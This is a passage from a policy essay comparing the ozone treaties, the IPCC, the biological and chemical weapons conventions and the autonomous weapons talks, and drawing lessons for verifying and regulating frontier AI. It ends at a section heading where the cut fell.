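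Trade rules made staying outside the protocol expensive. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. From 1993 they also could no longer deduct exports to non-parties from their own consumption, which gave producers good reason to prefer customers in countries that had joined. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30, its consumption was 90 tonnes when the exports went to parties and 120 when they went to non-parties.

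Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten more years to meet each limit. China and India still stayed out at first, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that an executive committee manages the fund, and that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects.

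### Why producers came to support the rules

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, an American company, was the largest and made about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

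American producers also feared that strict US rules would put them at a disadvantage to their European competitors. An environmental group had sued the US government to force a decision on CFCs, and members of Congress were drafting their own limits. In September 1986 the main American industry group dropped its opposition to international limits. There is little sign that the Americans secretly had substitutes ready, as some Europeans suspected.

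Few international problems give the most influential country as easy a choice as the US government had on ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion up to 2075 and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone.

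Governments signed the protocol in 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements in the month of the signing. Stronger evidence then quickly changed DuPont's position. On 4 March 1988 the company told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an expert panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont, which could afford the change, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

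### The results so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Since 2000, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole.

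The experts have issued the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of this year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in the 2070s, slightly later than the 2022 projection.

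The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still as high as in 2000. The size of the hole in a single year, whether large as in 2026 or small as in 2025, is therefore weak evidence of whether the protocol works.

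Scientists worry more about a gap in the rules that still lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products. The treaty's drafters allowed this because they assumed that almost none would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that typically 3.6 percent of production leaks, compared with the 0.5 percent in their reference case. If that continues, ozone over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late.

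The Kigali Amendment has also begun to work. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Braun's *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (2023) reported that the 2022 assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Governments report their own figures, but scientists can compare them with measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended in 2010. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists now see a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. In November 2026 the parties responded only by encouraging countries to share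 measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

Even this treaty depends on donors who may lose interest. The same meeting gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the previous three years' funding at $965 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

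### How the IPCC works

WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists review published studies and write three reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. A fourth report combines their findings. The IPCC does no original research.

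Governments are involved from start to finish. They approve each report's outline and nominate many of the authors, though a board of elected scientists makes the selection. Experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. For the 2021 report on the physical science, more than 230 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that their chapters do not support, which makes it hard to insert a false statement. Delegates can still remove true statements. In 2014 they deleted charts that grouped emissions by countries' income from a summary, though the material stayed in the longer report.

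In return, governments find it hard to dispute the text later. dpa's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026) points out that once approved, the findings count as a factual basis that all governments recognise. In 2021 even the large oil exporters accepted as "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet.

The ozone panel skips this step, and governments use its findings without editing them. Its scientists settled their latest executive summary at a five-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and were to send it to the Ozone Secretariat in September, according to NOAA's published schedule.

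Governments can also delay the IPCC's evidence. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the opponents. They say authors need more time for rigorous work and that a rushed schedule would make it harder for some countries to take part.

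According to the German news agency dpa, fossil fuel producers are trying to hold up the reports. That is plausible for Saudi Arabia but does not explain Kenya's position, and the schedule really is tight. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out four possible timetables. Under all four, only the first report would be out by June 2028, when the technical part of the stocktake ends. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but again postponed the decision on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

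### Why agreed science did not bring comparable cuts

Like the Vienna Convention, the UN climate convention of 1992 set a general aim, created regular meetings and left binding limits for later. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted emissions cuts averaging about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. The protocol also did not restrict trade with non-members, so a country lost little by staying out. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government must write and submit its own plan but has no duty to achieve it.

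Atmospheric carbon dioxide is now 53 percent above its preindustrial level, according to WMO figures in Daily Sabah's *COP31 reveals how climate risks outpace global action* (2026). After the 2022 ozone assessment, Petteri Taalas, then head of WMO, said that success with ozone set a precedent for moving away from fossil fuels. The comparison is encouraging but leaves out most of what makes fossil fuels harder to phase out. CFCs were a minor product for their makers, whereas fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy and much of the income of some governments. Substitutes for fossil fuels were also expensive in the 1990s.

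The climate talks in Turkey in November 2026 showed that countries can agree on the scientific facts and still fail to agree on a deal. *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026) reported that the EU and others rejected the final deal as too weak. According to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, the text did not mention fossil fuels, which oil producers strongly opposed naming. Under the consensus rule, either side could block the other.

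Climate diplomacy has still achieved something. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments never adopted, puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, compared with more than 4°C in some projections before the Paris Agreement. Cheaper technology probably accounts for much of this improvement. Renewable sources produced 33.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, slightly more than coal, and having these substitutes makes it easier for governments to cut emissions.

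### Where AI resembles each case

Like CFCs, frontier models come from a few companies, which already face different laws in Europe and California. Those differences give the companies a reason to want common rules, as DuPont did. Amodei and Altman asked for common standards or measures at the Security Council in September.

But DuPont could drop CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on. The US and Chinese governments also regard AI as a source of national power, and in that respect advanced AI is more like oil than CFCs. Its benefits spread through the whole economy, so a general limit would hurt many people outside the AI industry.

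The effect of evidence from the UN's Scientific Panel therefore depends on the rule that governments are considering. Such evidence could quickly move companies and governments to support a rule against models that help make pathogens more dangerous. Very few customers need that help, so a developer that removes the ability loses little revenue, and the safer model is a fairly good substitute for the original. A limit on general ability is much more like a limit on fossil fuels, because customers are paying for the ability itself. Better evidence of danger might still persuade governments to accept such a limit, but the climate talks suggest that they would mostly argue about who should bear the cost.

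The Scientific Panel is more like the ozone panels than the IPCC because its reports do not need governments' approval. It can publish faster, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. The Panel has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's technology panel. A regular report on which safeguards work, what they cost and how much less useful they make a model would help governments choose rules, and the Panel could write one without making recommendations.

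Governments would also need a way to act on such a report. An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure and let its members change a capability threshold without ratifying a new text. This would be more useful for AI than it was for CFCs, whose chemistry doesn't change. It would also require more trust, since a government could be bound by a limit it had voted against, on a technology it considers vital to its security.

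Starting with a weak treaty is also riskier for AI than it was for ozone. The cuts agreed in 1987 were too small to save the ozone layer, but governments had time to strengthen them, and the damage will mostly heal within this century. Governments could strengthen a weak AI treaty only if nothing irreversible happened first.

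## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is another weak treaty that governments hoped to strengthen later, and after more than fifty years it still has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, inspectors have visited private factories since 1997. Both treaties ban weapons whose ingredients and equipment also have civilian uses, such as making vaccines or plastics. Comparing them helps show what makes a dual-use technology possible to inspect.

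### The 1972 ban and the Soviet programme

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 because talks on chemical weapons were making no progress. Negotiators finished the text in 1971, and the treaty entered into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

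Governments could agree quickly partly because none had to accept checks. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes the arrangement as self-policing. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the offensive work in 1992, but Ward reports that Russian diplomats later repeated the tainted meat story.

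### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the revelations about the Soviet programme and a similar one in Iraq, members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned 343 pages of competing proposals into a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would declare certain laboratories and plants, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could request investigations of suspected violations.

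On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected Toth's text and said no amendment could save it. The State Department's International Information Programs published his reasons in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. Governments could declare only an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors could visit only some of the declared ones, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He said even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

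Inspections would put honest companies' secrets at risk. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its owner's market, and its layout can show competitors why it is efficient. The United States feared that inspections would expose its biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described. Mahley also objected to other countries' demands for an end to export controls on biological equipment.

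Supporters of the protocol did not expect visits to catch every cheat. They thought that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less confident that it could hide a programme. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that, according to an official close to the talks, the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in the Clinton White House, said that the Clinton administration would have embraced it.

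Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted any laboratory holding less than a fixed quantity of a pathogen to count as innocent, which could have protected a secret programme. Iran insisted on settling the dispute over exports first. On 4 May, almost three months before Mahley's speech, China, Iran, Pakistan and others issued a joint statement asking to go back to the older draft. Under the consensus rule, any of them could have blocked a final text.

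As deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, Ward had a reason to spread the blame, but the joint statement supports his account. The United States probably ended talks that were in serious trouble. But because it refused even an amended text, nobody could find out how far other countries might have moved. Mahley's technical case was much stronger against routine visits than against investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Washington itself wanted such investigations, and they might have exposed the truth about Sverdlovsk.

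That December, barely an hour before the close of a three-week review conference, the United States demanded that members also end the mandate to negotiate, according to Frontline's *Verification woes*. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) said the demand compounded the original error.

### The working group in late 2026

The biological convention has no agency of its own, only an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva that organises meetings and collects voluntary declarations. The unit started with three staff in 2006 and later gained a fourth post. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical convention, has about 500 staff.

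In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the biological convention, and verification returned to the agenda for the first time in 21 years. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no paragraph is final until every state accepts the whole report, and at that session several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks.

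CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification and opposed letting donors that are not member states, such as the EU, pay into a fund for poorer countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the export dispute that divided negotiators in 2001 was still unresolved.

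The group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. The draft would set up one body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation and a further working group to discuss verification, but even if adopted in full it would not create an inspectorate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members hold a review conference only every five years, so if they miss the one in 2027, the next will be in 2032. The group's chairman told delegates in August that people were already using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

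### How inspectors check chemical companies

Negotiators took about two decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran helped them finish it in September 1992. The United States and 129 other countries signed it in January 1993, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, five days after the US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

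The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Companies and inspectors need something more definite, so negotiators also drew up three lists, called schedules. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, sets out the rules for each:

| Chemicals | Civilian use | Notice of a routine inspection | Length of inspection |
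|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Little or none | 24 hours | Agreed for each site |
| Schedule 2: other important ingredients | Low to moderate | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with large commercial uses | High | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Many unlisted organic chemicals | High | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |

A company that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical reports its production to its government every year, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. A company that makes a Schedule 3 chemical for plastics, for example, may get five days' notice of an inspection. The inspectors then have one day to check that the plant matches its declaration, and the company can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty.

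Any member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, though it can negotiate over what the inspectors see. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

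The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* argues that routine inspections exist to build confidence, and that governments should use challenge inspections to pursue suspected violations. If governments never request challenge inspections, they aren't using the convention's best tool for finding a hidden plant.

Routine inspections are also few. The OPCW's 2027 budget pays for 241 at industrial sites, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in 1993. Many make nothing they must declare, but even a declared plant can go years without an inspection.

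### Why the chemical industry helped

After the First World War, part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 ban on using poison gas. By 1978 the main trade association supported a full ban. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that its members no longer made chemical weapons, and that public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam had shown them that military work could damage their reputation. They also preferred to help write the rules rather than leave them to diplomats alone.

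Negotiators needed to learn how factories worked. The Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with disarmament, had organised visits to chemical plants since the late 1970s (Trapp 2012, *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In Canberra in 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. American companies tested the draft rules in seven full trial inspections, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*.

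Companies won limits on the length of inspections and the right to shroud sensitive equipment. They also helped shape an annex on how the OPCW must protect confidential information. About ten years after the convention entered into force, the International Council of Chemical Associations reported no major problems with the OPCW's handling of business secrets. This is fairly good evidence that the protection worked, because the industry would have had good reason to complain if inspectors had leaked secrets.

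In 1991 the companies asked for wider inspections than governments would accept. Most plants making the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so Western companies wanted random inspections of every plant that could make weapons or their ingredients, including competitors' plants elsewhere. The US government favoured the idea at first but then worried about sensitive military sites. Negotiators widened the inspections, but by less than industry had proposed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, governments' security secrets caused much more difficulty in the talks than trade secrets did.

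### Destroyed stockpiles and the attacks in Syria

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last weapon in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, everything its members had declared (OPCW, 2023). The work finished 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated as large a declared arsenal under inspection. The convention has 193 members, and four countries remain outside it.

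Syria shows the limits of relying on declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. The OPCW's investigators later found the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

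Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who was to blame for chemical attacks in Syria. The chemical convention's members can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. They did so in 2018 to give the OPCW the power to identify those responsible, and again in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The biological convention's members work by consensus, so Syria's allies could have blocked similar measures there.

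President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors have cooperated. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions left over from the old programme. Members have since restored Syria's rights, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It accuses Russia of a nerve agent attack in England in 2018 and of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine.

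### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

Quantity accounts for much of the difference. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, and companies make the main ingredients in a limited number of plants with recognisable safety equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself. Ward points out that a few kilograms of a biological weapon could harm many thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in one room.

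Chemical weapons also tend to leave residues that a laboratory can identify and that have few innocent explanations. Finding a dangerous organism proves little, because such organisms occur in nature and vaccine researchers keep them for legitimate reasons. Even an outbreak may be natural, which is why the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk lasted so long.

Destroying a biological stockpile gives little lasting assurance, because a state could use ordinary civilian plants to replace it quickly. A state that has destroyed thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons needs longer to rebuild its arsenal, and inspectors are more likely to notice.

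These technical differences only partly explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. Chemical companies campaigned for their convention, whereas in the biological talks the American government was divided and several participants were suspected of cheating. Even under better political conditions in 2001, however, biological laboratories would have been just as hard to count.

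### Which features AI shares

Training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons than biological ones. It takes many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and few organisations can afford it. Governments could list the largest data centres, and an undeclared one would be suspicious, as an undeclared chemical plant is. But the list would not show what anyone was training there, so inspectors would also have to judge the purpose of the work, as they would with biological research.

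Running a finished model is much closer to the biological case, because it needs far fewer chips than training and ordinary data centres can do it. Someone who has kept a copy of the weights can restart a deleted model almost at once, so a government that watched a company delete a model would gain less assurance than the OPCW got in Kentucky.

Neither activity leaves anything like a chemical residue. Training produces records of chip and power use, but the operator keeps most of them and could alter them. Inspectors do have one advantage with AI, since they can test a model's abilities if the company gives them access.

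Trade secrets would be harder to protect in an AI inspection than in a chemical plant. A chemical company can cover a piece of equipment and still show that it is not making weapons. An AI company's most valuable secrets are its weights and training methods, which may be what an inspector most needs to examine. Chemical companies had also stopped making the product that the treaty banned, while AI companies make their money from the models that inspectors would test.

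Amodei suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Without verification, it would have the same weakness as the 1972 convention. It would also add little to states' obligations, since the convention already forbids them to make such weapons by any means. Its main value would be new duties for companies whose models could help others make these weapons.

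## The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent longer trying to agree on binding international rules for autonomous weapons than for any other use of AI. A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Diplomats first met to discuss them in 2014 but have not begun formal treaty negotiations. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028.

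The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and most members now want a protocol on autonomous weapons. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Governments then set up an official Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can join. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which are not binding and do not identify any weapon that nobody should build. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and the technology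 should not be described as if it were human.

Members hold a review conference every five years. At the one in 2021, supporters of binding rules failed to overcome resistance from Russia, the United States and others, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Since then, governments have widened the experts' task in small steps:

| Decided in | Task |
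|---|---|
| 2021 | Elaborate "possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form in 2028 |

The group finished the "elements" on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran past midnight. The July draft was fairly demanding, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

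Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the final text keeps a definition of the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, the text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or the four qualities that the July draft required of a system. The loss of predictability matters most, because a commander can limit a weapon's effects only if they know roughly how it will behave. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

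### The November 2026 conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the review conference to start negotiations on a treaty and finish them within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. At about 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November, delegates settled on two years.

Under the new mandate, the experts will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open". The experts will again work by consensus, so the states that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block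 a treaty in 2028.

Russia led the opposition, and two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Accounts of the French and German positions differ. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists them among the opponents. Stanciuc's account best explains the discrepancy. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", so either could be counted as a supporter or an opponent.

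### What the consensus rule changed

The rule affected the wording long before November. The day before the experts adopted their report, the chairman explained that he had deleted a paragraph because he could find no verb that everyone accepted (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, session transcript). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis". Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text.

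Consensus also allowed a state to agree to the text without accepting that it should lead to a binding instrument. Türkiye put on record that the group's work should be neither a step towards such an instrument nor the basis for one.

In November, Russia used the rule on procedure to block the agenda on the first day, demanding that observers, including the EU, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Delegates had to negotiate informally, without the observers, and never carried out the review of the convention they had come for. Russia had used similar tactics before, forcing the 2024 annual meeting into informal mode (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil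 Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

The threat of a veto also weakened the demands of countries in favour of rules. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, Stanciuc reported. By then more than 95 countries had spoken in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

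A majority vote would have produced a mandate, and perhaps a treaty, but it could not have made the United States or Russia join. The consensus rule mostly determined whether other countries could use this forum to make rules for themselves.

### The General Assembly votes and the missed deadline

Large majorities in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, have supported action every year since 2023:

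| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | A new UN forum for discussion |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the "elements", with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The first three rows show votes of the full Assembly, as recorded in Human Rights Watch (2024) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 2026 figures come from a vote on 29 October in the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament. News reports up to early December mention no full Assembly vote on the same text.

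Support stayed at about the same level while the requests grew more ambitious, which suggests that most governments meant what they voted for. But the opposition became more important when the United States, which had voted for the first resolution, joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus against the latest one. China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told AFP that China's ambiguity was calculated, since the country supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

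In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported. Governments missed that target without having started negotiations. Three days after the Geneva conference, Guterres asked the Security Council only for negotiations to begin urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

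### A ban, a code or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and regulates the rest. Its best argument is that whoever activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, but the law requires judgements that depend on those facts. For example, a soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is launched. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law.

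For other targets, it would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be full of civilians when the weapon finds it in the afternoon. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but negotiators removed it.

The United States prefers a voluntary code. In 2021 its delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. Armed forces that build these weapons could adopt it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changes. This is a good argument for a code written quickly, but it is much less convincing if the code would take five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments can agree on a whole treaty in 15 months.

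Russia says existing humanitarian law is enough, The Insider reported. The strongest argument for this position is that the law applies regardless of the technology. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether an officer or a machine chose the target, and a new treaty could imply that anything it doesn't mention is allowed. But general duties do not specify how reliable a system must be or who is to blame when it fails. Governments accepted that general duties were not enough for blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995 although the law of war already applied to them.

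The case for acting early depends partly on whether armies already use autonomous weapons, and the evidence is unclear. Experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Activists say that armies in some conflicts have deployed drones that can strike independently. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a person approved a particular strike, which would also make a ban difficult to verify.

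### The landmine route

The convention's members faced a similar deadlock over antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. In May 1996 they agreed to tighten the rules on mines but not to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention and return to Ottawa to sign it within 14 months.

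Austria drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments negotiated it outside the convention under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The others refused, and it withdrew. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

The states willing to ban anti-personnel mines agreed on a complete ban in less time than the autonomous weapons group now has for its next report. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States, for example, stopped using the mines almost entirely after 1991, though in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

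The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was made among willing states, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all feel threatened by Russia, have since left the treaty. Such a ban is therefore vulnerable when its members fear a neighbour that never accepted it.

Campaigners repeated the method with cluster munitions, when governments left the convention's talks and agreed on a separate ban in 2008, after 15 months. The convention's members have adopted no new restrictions on a weapon since 1996, although they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. For autonomous weapons, the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, and Stop Killer Robots has identified the Assembly as an alternative.

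Such a treaty would probably change the behaviour of non-members less than the mine ban did. A mine is a recognisable object, and its victims are evidence of its use. A remotely controlled drone may need only a software update to become autonomous. Many armies could also do without antipersonnel mines, whereas the leading military powers expect autonomy to decide future wars. A separate treaty could still set a standard for the many countries that buy weapons rather than develop them, and manufacturers would have to meet it to sell to those countries.

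### Military AI outside the civilian talks

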